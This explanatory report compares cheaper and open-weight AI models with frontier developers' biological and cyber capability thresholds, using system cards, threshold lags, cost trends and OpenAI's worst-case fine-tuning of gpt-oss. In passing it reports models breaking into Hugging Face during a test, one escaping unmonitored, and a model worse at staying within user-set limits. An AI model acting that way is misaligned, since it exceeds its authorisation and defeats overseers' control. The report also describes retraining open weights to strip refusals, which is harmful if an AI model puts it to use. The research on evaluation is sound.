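# Whether cheaper AI models are reaching the biological and cyber capability thresholds of frontier developers

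## What the thresholds are, what counts as cheap, and how a lag is measured

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks. In these, each developer names the dangers it will test its models for, sets the level of ability at which each danger becomes serious, called a capability threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Safeguards can include training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, account monitoring, limits on access, and security against theft of the model. The first framework dates from September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve frameworks by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

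Biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the most common dangers in these documents. The severity of harm required to count varies widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, sets the threshold at more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars.

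A threshold binds only the developer that wrote it. If another company releases a model with the same abilities and no safeguards, the first company's precautions protect the public much less. OpenAI's rules let it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system (levels described below) without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The abilities of cheaper models can therefore affect a developer's safeguards even if it sells no cheap models itself.

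### The biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. A model with High capability increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

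Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The table paraphrases each threshold's wording.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background |
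| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable development of a highly dangerous novel threat; or, connected to equipment, complete the whole making of a regulated or novel one | An expert in the first case, the model alone in the second |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets; or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Largely the model |
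| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal | The model alone |
| Anthropic CBRN-3 (version 2.2) | Significantly help to create or obtain, and deploy, a CBRN weapon | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 (version 2.2) | Substantially raise the capacity to develop such weapons, for example through novel designs | State programmes of moderate means, with expert teams |
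| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Give enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Google DeepMind cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified |

Anthropic now uses the thresholds CB-1, for help with chemical or biological weapons that are not novel, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. They roughly match the chemical and biological parts of CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Much writing about Claude still uses an older label, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It names the set of deployment and security safeguards that CBRN-3 triggered, not a test score, so an "ASL-3 model" is one Anthropic released under those safeguards.

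Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, includes Anthropic in a table of members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The entry is the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. But it comes from a passage in version 2.2, reproduced at length by METR, that lists capabilities for further investigation. Anthropic wrote there that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require "are not clear at present", and promised ongoing assessment. Under that wording, a cheaper model that matches a Claude model on cyber tests reaches no named Anthropic level, and the nearest named levels are OpenAI's.

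The biological thresholds mostly concern what a person could do with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found near-agreement among its members on one core test, whether a model significantly enables people of limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. There was less agreement about help to experts. In cyber, the Forum found two common thresholds, help to non-experts and attacks that a model carries out end to end by itself. OpenAI's wording is almost entirely about the second. A tester can put a model in a simulated network and watch whether it completes an attack, which is fairly close to what OpenAI's wording describes. A multiple-choice virology test is much less direct evidence of whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory. Direct evidence in biology comes from controlled trials of uplift, meaning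 how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, and such trials are slow and expensive.

Thresholds also differ in which "other resources" they compare a model with. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology uses the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as new models come out. Amazon's framework uses other publicly available research and tools. On a natural reading, that baseline rises as good open models spread, so a new model could be more capable than its predecessor and yet add less to what anyone can already get. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting but may fit badly as the surrounding risk changes. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves the developer to judge.

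### When developers first treated a model as having reached them

Anthropic was the first to act on a biological threshold, releasing Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, with the confidence it wanted, that the model had passed CBRN-3, though it had not established that the model had done so.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it could help a novice to the degree the threshold describes. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the agent did rate "high", without mentioning that this was a precaution.

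OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber. The first launch it later treated that way was of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, again as a precaution.

Within a month, OpenAI went from saying it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra to concluding that the model had it. The first statement appeared on 7 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, which OpenAI had not yet claimed. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company has put at that level. The new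 evidence came from assessments led by human experts, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

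| Threshold | First model | Date | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CBRN-3 (ASL-3 safeguards) | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule it out |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Precaution |
| OpenAI High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Precaution |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Found to meet the wording |

For cheaper models, the last column matters more than the dates. If an open model equaled Claude Opus 4 on every biology test that Anthropic ran, a developer as cautious as Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for the open model either. But those results would not show that the open model can enable a science graduate to make a weapon, because Anthropic never established that for Opus 4. Matching Astra would support a much stronger conclusion.

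Even a cautious developer can date a threshold crossing too late, because it can only classify the abilities it has noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

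According to the same article, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. When it classified Astra two weeks after the announcement, it restated the 2025 conditions, so those are the ones Astra met.

### Why a claim about a cheaper model needs a reference model

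None of the thresholds in the first table is a pass mark, such as 70% on a named cyber test, against which anyone could check a new model. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it picks in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the line. The results go to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which can call for deeper work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The final decision is a judgment on all the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that, across the industry, a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would.

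METR names two developers that rely more heavily on numbers, Magic and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry is that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures how well a model refuses, so a very capable model with good refusal training would pass, as would a model that knew no biology and declined to discuss it.

Outsiders have no pass mark to apply, so they compare models. They start with a frontier model that its developer has already classified, called the reference model. If a cheaper model gets the same score, they conclude that it probably belongs at the same level. Developers also reason this way. The Frontier Model Forum suggests filtering models first by training compute, then benchmarking a new model against a reference model to see whether it represents a material change.

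The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on the test. Two models can tie on a narrow cyber task, a self-contained exercise in one skill such as reverse engineering, and still differ widely on a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. If the developer classified the reference model based on its range results, a tie on the narrow task is weak evidence about the threshold. Public exercises have another weakness, since their solutions may have been in a model's training data.

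The two models also need the same elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Developers do not standardise elicitation, so the Frontier Model Forum warns that results from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also holds that tests should include further training if the developer plans to release the model's parameters, because users will be able to train the model too. Testers who only send questions to an open model over the internet skip that step and may well underestimate the model.

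### Price, size and free weights

People call a model cheap for three different reasons, and the difference matters here because each removes a different obstacle to misuse.

One measure of cheapness is price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and a low price lets a user buy many attempts at a hard task. Where testers report it, the cost per completed task is a better measure than the price per token, because a model with a higher token price can still cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens or fails less often. A model at a tenth of the price that needs ten times as many tokens costs the same per attempt, and if it also fails more often, it costs more per success. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded far more often than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of recent browser flaws, and used far fewer output tokens.

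A model can also be cheap because it is small. A model consists of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and one with few enough of them runs on a laptop or a single graphics card. The user pays for the hardware and electricity but doesn't need an account with any company, so no company sees the requests.

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights, or parameters, of an open-weight model for free, whereas users reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls. OpenAI lists the claims on which protection against malicious users can rest: that the model robustly refuses, that monitoring catches people before they do unacceptable harm, and that only trustworthy people get access. A developer that releases the weights cannot monitor downloaded copies or control who uses them. Those copies keep their refusal training, but their owners can change it, and nobody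 can recall the files.

Models with free weights can still be very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a thousand gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card holds around 32, so running it privately takes a server with many specialised chips. Renting access can still be very cheap, because a hosting company spreads the cost of that server over thousands of customers, and because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, though they must keep all of them in memory. But the hosting company could in principle look at what a customer is doing, so someone with bad intentions who wants privacy would have to pay for their own server.

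Frontier developers sell some models at lower prices, but users can still access them only through the developer's interface, with whatever safeguards the developer chooses to apply.

### Lag and threshold lag

Two differences between dates describe how far behind a cheaper model is.

*Lag = the cheaper model's release date − the release date of the first frontier model to reach the same score.*

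*Threshold lag = the release date of a cheaper model that matches the reference model's scores − the date on which a developer first treated that reference model as having reached the threshold.*

The lag and the threshold lag can differ, as an invented example shows. A developer classifies its model A as High in cyber on 1 March and releases it on 1 April, with a score of 60% on some test. On 1 October another company releases an open-weight model B, which also scores 60%. The lag is six months, counted from A's release, and the threshold lag is seven, counted from A's classification. If a third company's model had already scored 60% on 1 January, but its developer had never classified it, the lag would be nine months and the threshold lag would still be seven.

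With real models, the starting date needs as much care as the score. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and made its designation on 1 September. Counting from the earlier date makes any threshold lag 25 days longer. The later date is the right one because OpenAI had not yet decided on 7 August. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, the only date available is that of the precautionary decision.

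Measured lags also contain errors, some of which come from the test scores. A model that solves 60% of 50 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level, from sampling alone. A rival that scores 52% may be just as good or clearly worse. Counting it as a match may make the lag too short, but waiting for a model that scores 60% may delay the match by one release and add months to the lag because of a four-task difference. Many cyber tests are no bigger than this. The internal set OpenAI used to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has 20 vulnerabilities.

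Tests near their ceiling make a lag look shorter than it is. When two models both score close to 100%, the test can no longer show which is better, and the weaker one appears to have caught up. Scores can rise toward the ceiling quickly. OpenAI reported that its score on capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers had leaked into the training data, and built the 20-item set from more recent flaws. A cheaper model that scored 100% on the original ExploitBench would have tied with Astra, but on a test that OpenAI no longer trusted to measure Astra's ability.

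Release dates also trail the point at which a model has the ability in question, and by different amounts at different companies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company had test results good enough to raise the question of Critical capability by 7 August and released Astra on 3 September. During that gap of at least 27 days, it delayed parts of the work to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that releases its parameters as soon as training ends has no such gap, so a lag between release dates makes the cheaper model look closer to the frontier than it is. This measure also leaves out unreleased models, which have no release date. Fortune (2026) reports that one such OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

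## The cheaper models that frontier developers sell

Frontier developers sell a flagship model, which costs the most per token, and one or more faster, cheaper models for routine work. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards it has. These cards are the most direct evidence on whether cheaper models reach the thresholds, because each developer applies its own thresholds to its own models and can also test them with the safeguards switched off.

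By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each put cheaper models in the same class as their flagships. Anthropic treats both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cyber, the same level as a flagship that costs four times as much. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second.

| Cheaper model | Release | Price | Flagship's price | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
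|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 3 / 15 | 15 / 75 (Opus 4) | ASL-3 safeguards | No formal level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 1 / 5 | 15 / 75 (Opus 4) | ASL-2 safeguards, below the threshold | No formal level |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 2.50 / 15 | 5 / 30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | High | High |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 1 / 6 | 5 / 30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | High | High |
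| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Lower-cost tier | Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | No formal level |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Small-model tier | Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | No formal level |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 2 / 10 | 8 / 40 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | High | Critical |

### Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models

Anthropic's main tiers, from the most expensive down, are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In May 2025 only Claude Opus 4 triggered the stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which cost a fifth as much, under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers both models. The biological tests included trials of how much a model helps people plan to acquire a weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model, long virology tasks and questions about DNA synthesis screening.

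That difference lasted about four months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September 2025, at the same price as Sonnet 4. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes substantial gains in reasoning and mathematics over Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3.

Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest tier, followed in October 2025 at a third of the price of the mid-tier Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 but kept Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 because it judged that Haiku 4.5 posed only limited risk of helping anyone make such weapons.

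A year later, Anthropic (2026) treated Haiku 5.5, a model in the cheapest tier, as CB-1, meaning that it could be of real help with known weapons to people who have only basic technical training. On four automated tests related to that threshold, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or exceeded Sonnet 5 but scored below Opus 5. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no human experts or participants, reasoning that the model is not at the frontier. It therefore inferred the class from test scores, and no experiment shows a novice doing better with Haiku 5.5 than without it.

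A developer can also treat a model as CB-1 even if it thinks the model's help is probably small. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it called the model's uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons "limited", though it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. It still gave Sonnet 5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it later gave Haiku 5.5.

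Sonnet 5.5 is closer to its flagship. On three automated tests related to CB-1, Anthropic found that it scored close to Opus 5.5 and at least as high as Sonnet 5. On the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one number, Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scores 169.12. But in the abilities that matter for developing new weapons, Anthropic judges Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 and no better than Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks.

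For CB-2, Anthropic largely infers the cheaper models' status from the flagship's. Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2 and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach it either. It applies the same argument to Haiku 5.5. The argument is sound as long as the cheaper model is weaker at everything the threshold depends on. It works only for negative findings, because a weaker model may fall short of a threshold that the flagship reaches. Anthropic therefore needed separate CB-1 scores for Sonnet and Haiku.

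One Haiku 5.5 result tests this assumption. On one part of a task about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, the model did better than Opus 5 and the much more capable Claude Mythos 5.1. It then had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion probably stands. Still, a model that is weaker on most tests can be stronger on others, and a developer that skips the expensive human tests on its small models is less likely to notice these exceptions.

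If Anthropic has underrated its flagships against CB-2, it also has less reason to be confident about the cheaper models it cleared by comparison with them. MCNAIR, reviewing Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, encouraged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more human studies and commission independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test was an RNA design task from May 2026.

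Models in the same class do not always have the same safeguards. Those on Opus 5.5 are broader and also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower safeguards from Opus 5, which include automated filters meant to block help with known weapons. A customer doing advanced biology may therefore face fewer restrictions on the cheaper models. Anthropic justifies this by saying those models are less capable.

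None of these models has a cyber class. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records. In its 2026 summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the company assesses the models for alignment risk, AI research ability, and chemical and biological weapons, but gives no matching decision on cyber. Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill there likely reflects general gains, but the origin of that skill doesn't make it less useful to an attacker.

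Anthropic measured how often the models refuse by giving each one 61 cyber requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware, and running each request ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 85.2% and Opus 5.5 81.0%. Haiku 4.5 had refused 66.6%. By this measure, the cheaper models are no easier to misuse than the flagship, Opus 5.5, although roughly one harmful request in six or seven got past each cheaper model's refusal training.

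### OpenAI's Terra, Luna and Sol

In April 2025, OpenAI found that neither its o3 model nor the cheaper o4-mini reached its High capability threshold in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, treats all three models in the family, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Terra cost half as much as Sol, and Luna a fifth as much, according to thezvi's blog post *GPT-5.6*. The safeguards differed by model, and OpenAI said it had adapted them to each one's abilities.

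In August, OpenAI updated Sol and Luna and kept both at High in the biological and cyber domains. It also gave people on ChatGPT's free plan a new default model. This was apparently Luna, since paying subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans got the updated Sol.

In OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Astra is the flagship and Sol is a cheaper model for everyday work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol was a flagship, which OpenAI assessed at High in cyber, below Critical. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI suspected that contamination had affected Astra's score.

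OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the token price. OpenAI released Sol after deciding against a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at staying within the limits that users set, so for a while Sol was the only GPT-6.1 model on sale. None of the three areas is a threshold test, and similar performance in them is weak evidence of similar performance in attacking hardened systems.

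OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Its central finding, as quoted in thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that both new models, Astra and Sol, "meet the Critical threshold for Cybersecurity capabilities" and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. This is firmer language than OpenAI used for the GPT-5.6 family, which it was "treating" as High.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports scores from an internal OpenAI test on flaws that became public between June and August 2026 in the Chrome browser and V8, its engine for running JavaScript. To succeed, a model had to get the target to run code of the attacker's choosing.

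| Model | Token price (input / output) | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 | 53.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 / 10 | 50.5% |

GPT-6.2 Sol scored three percentage points below the GPT-6.2 flagship and 19 points above GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. The percentages are consistent with 200 attempts per model, for example ten at each of 20 flaws. If that is the design and the attempts are independent, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about ten points. Sol's lead over Astra would then be larger than the margin, while the gap between the two GPT-6.2 models would be within it. Repeated attempts at the same flaw aren't independent, so the actual margin could be wider.

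The test covers only part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, because it uses known flaws and the definition also includes finding unknown ones in hardened systems. For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence of that ability came from work led by human experts. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems when the security firm Irregular tested it. One of them would let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. The flagship made those discoveries, and the case for Sol relies more on its near-tie in the internal test and on OpenAI's overall judgment. In Irregular's evaluation, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

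I would put considerable weight on the rating all the same.

Because of the rating, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on both models. It acknowledges that this hampers some legitimate security research. According to Infobae, both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work.

Those restrictions matter because Sol is widely available. ChatGPT Plus subscribers have had it since launch day. In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted what the two models refuse. Plus subscribers therefore have access to a model with Critical ability, but they have to defeat its safeguards to use that ability for an attack.

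However, OpenAI rates Astra High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, but Sol below High. thezvi points out that the gap between the two models is very small on OpenAI's version of a general capability index, although they differ substantially on several other tests. As with Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the index does not reliably show which thresholds a cheaper model shares with the flagship.

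Most of the published outside work on biology concerns Astra, the flagship model. The passages quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe a simulated laboratory exercise and a session with two pandemic experts, both of which used Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is also about Astra. Sol's High rating in biology is supported by less independent testing.

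### How long the cheaper tier took

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Sol, with the same rating, on 17 November. The threshold lag is therefore at most 77 days. It would be shorter if GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI sold earlier, also had a Critical rating.

| Threshold | First model in the class | Cheaper model in the class | Threshold lag |
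|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CBRN-3, now roughly CB-1 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | About 4 months |
| The same, for the cheapest tier | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | About 17 months |
| OpenAI High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 9 July 2026 | At most 154 days |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November 2026 | At most 77 days |

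The lags of 154 days and then 77 are upper limits for two different thresholds, so they cannot establish that lags are getting shorter. They also depend on when a company chooses to launch a product. They don't predict how soon a rival will catch up, because OpenAI already had the data and methods behind Astra when it built the next Sol, and a rival would have to reproduce them.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

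*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, work that costs $10 today would cost $1 to $2 in a year and 10 to 40 cents in two. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, so applying the rate to cyberattacks or biology is an extrapolation.

Zhu, in a paper of August 2026, questions whether the price per completed task, as opposed to the price per token, is still falling.

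OpenAI's latest figures point to a fall in the cost per task. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two models were released 75 days apart, and a decline of 5 to 10 times a year would cut the cost over that period by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6. The list price of ordinary tokens fell by 20%, which cannot account for most of the saving. OpenAI says the new model uses fewer output tokens, and it also cut the price of cached input, text that the system has already processed, by 60%. These are OpenAI's own figures for a benchmark it chose to advertise, so they are better evidence that the cost per task can still fall quickly than that it generally does.

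The comparison between tiers is similar. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra costs $23.80 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol costs $5.47, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. Astra solved 68.1% of the tasks, so each success cost about $35. Sol would be cheaper per success if it solved more than about 16%.

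Token prices allow only a rough estimate of the cost per success on the browser test. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra and succeeded 1.6 times as often. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, then 75 days after Astra's release, each success cost about an eighth as much with Sol as with Astra.

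## Models small enough to run on one machine

People who run a small open-weight model on their own hardware keep their requests private, but the model is weaker than the ones frontier developers sell. OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, released on 5 August 2025, is the most thorough public attempt to measure how much weaker, using a developer's own capability thresholds.

"One machine" can mean anything from a laptop to a computer with a data-centre graphics card. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card made for data centres. A top gaming card falls between the two and can hold a compressed model of about 30 billion parameters.

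### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b that a capable attacker could make. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Developers had usually judged an open-weight model's risk by how often the released version refused harmful requests, which doesn't account for the fact that anyone who has the weights can retrain it.

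The OpenAI team trained one version of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and made two more with extra training, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. It kept all of them private. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability, so refusal training alone would not stop an attacker who can retrain the model.

The reference model was o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model that spring. The company had rated o3 below High in both domains. In biology, the team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table compares the biology-trained version with human experts.

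| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
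| TroubleshootingBench, errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model did well on written knowledge but poorly at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point above o3 on the hands-on knowledge test and below it on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more automated tests, on which the trained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. But in SecureBio's broader assessment, which included manual probing, the model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

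The shortfall was clearer in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and tested it on a separate professional-level set, counting an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. It scored three percentage points below o3. On five cyber ranges, four of them easy, neither model completed any scenario without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses in long tasks: the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. More cyber training did little to fix these weaknesses.

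Repeated attempts would help somewhat. The team estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of an open-source program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network are likely to attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyber, even after the extra training. That conclusion looks sound for cyber in August 2025, since o3 was well below High. The biology finding had much less room for error. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only 19 days before the gpt-oss release, and o3, which gpt-oss roughly tied with on SecureBio's automated tests, was already close to the threshold. The study found that gpt-oss fell slightly short of a model below the threshold, but it did not use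 ChatGPT agent as a reference, so it does not show how far gpt-oss was from a model above the threshold.

OpenAI put only the larger model through this process. The conclusion about gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop, assumes that it is weaker than the larger model in every relevant capability.

### What the outside reviewers questioned

METR (2025), SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. OpenAI limited recommendations to better elicitation or additional tests, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its published account after asking it to remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

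METR counts eight of its 17 recommendations as adopted and a ninth as partly addressed. The ninth, which matters most here, was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that the decision is holistic. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss trailed experts on two troubleshooting tests, but not how much better it would have had to do to count as High.

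The decision relied heavily on ProtocolQA. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's established biology tests except ProtocolQA. An early version of ProtocolQA also overstated models' scores, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran the models. The reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap in the assessment. Results from the newer TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not online, support the same conclusion and somewhat strengthen the finding.

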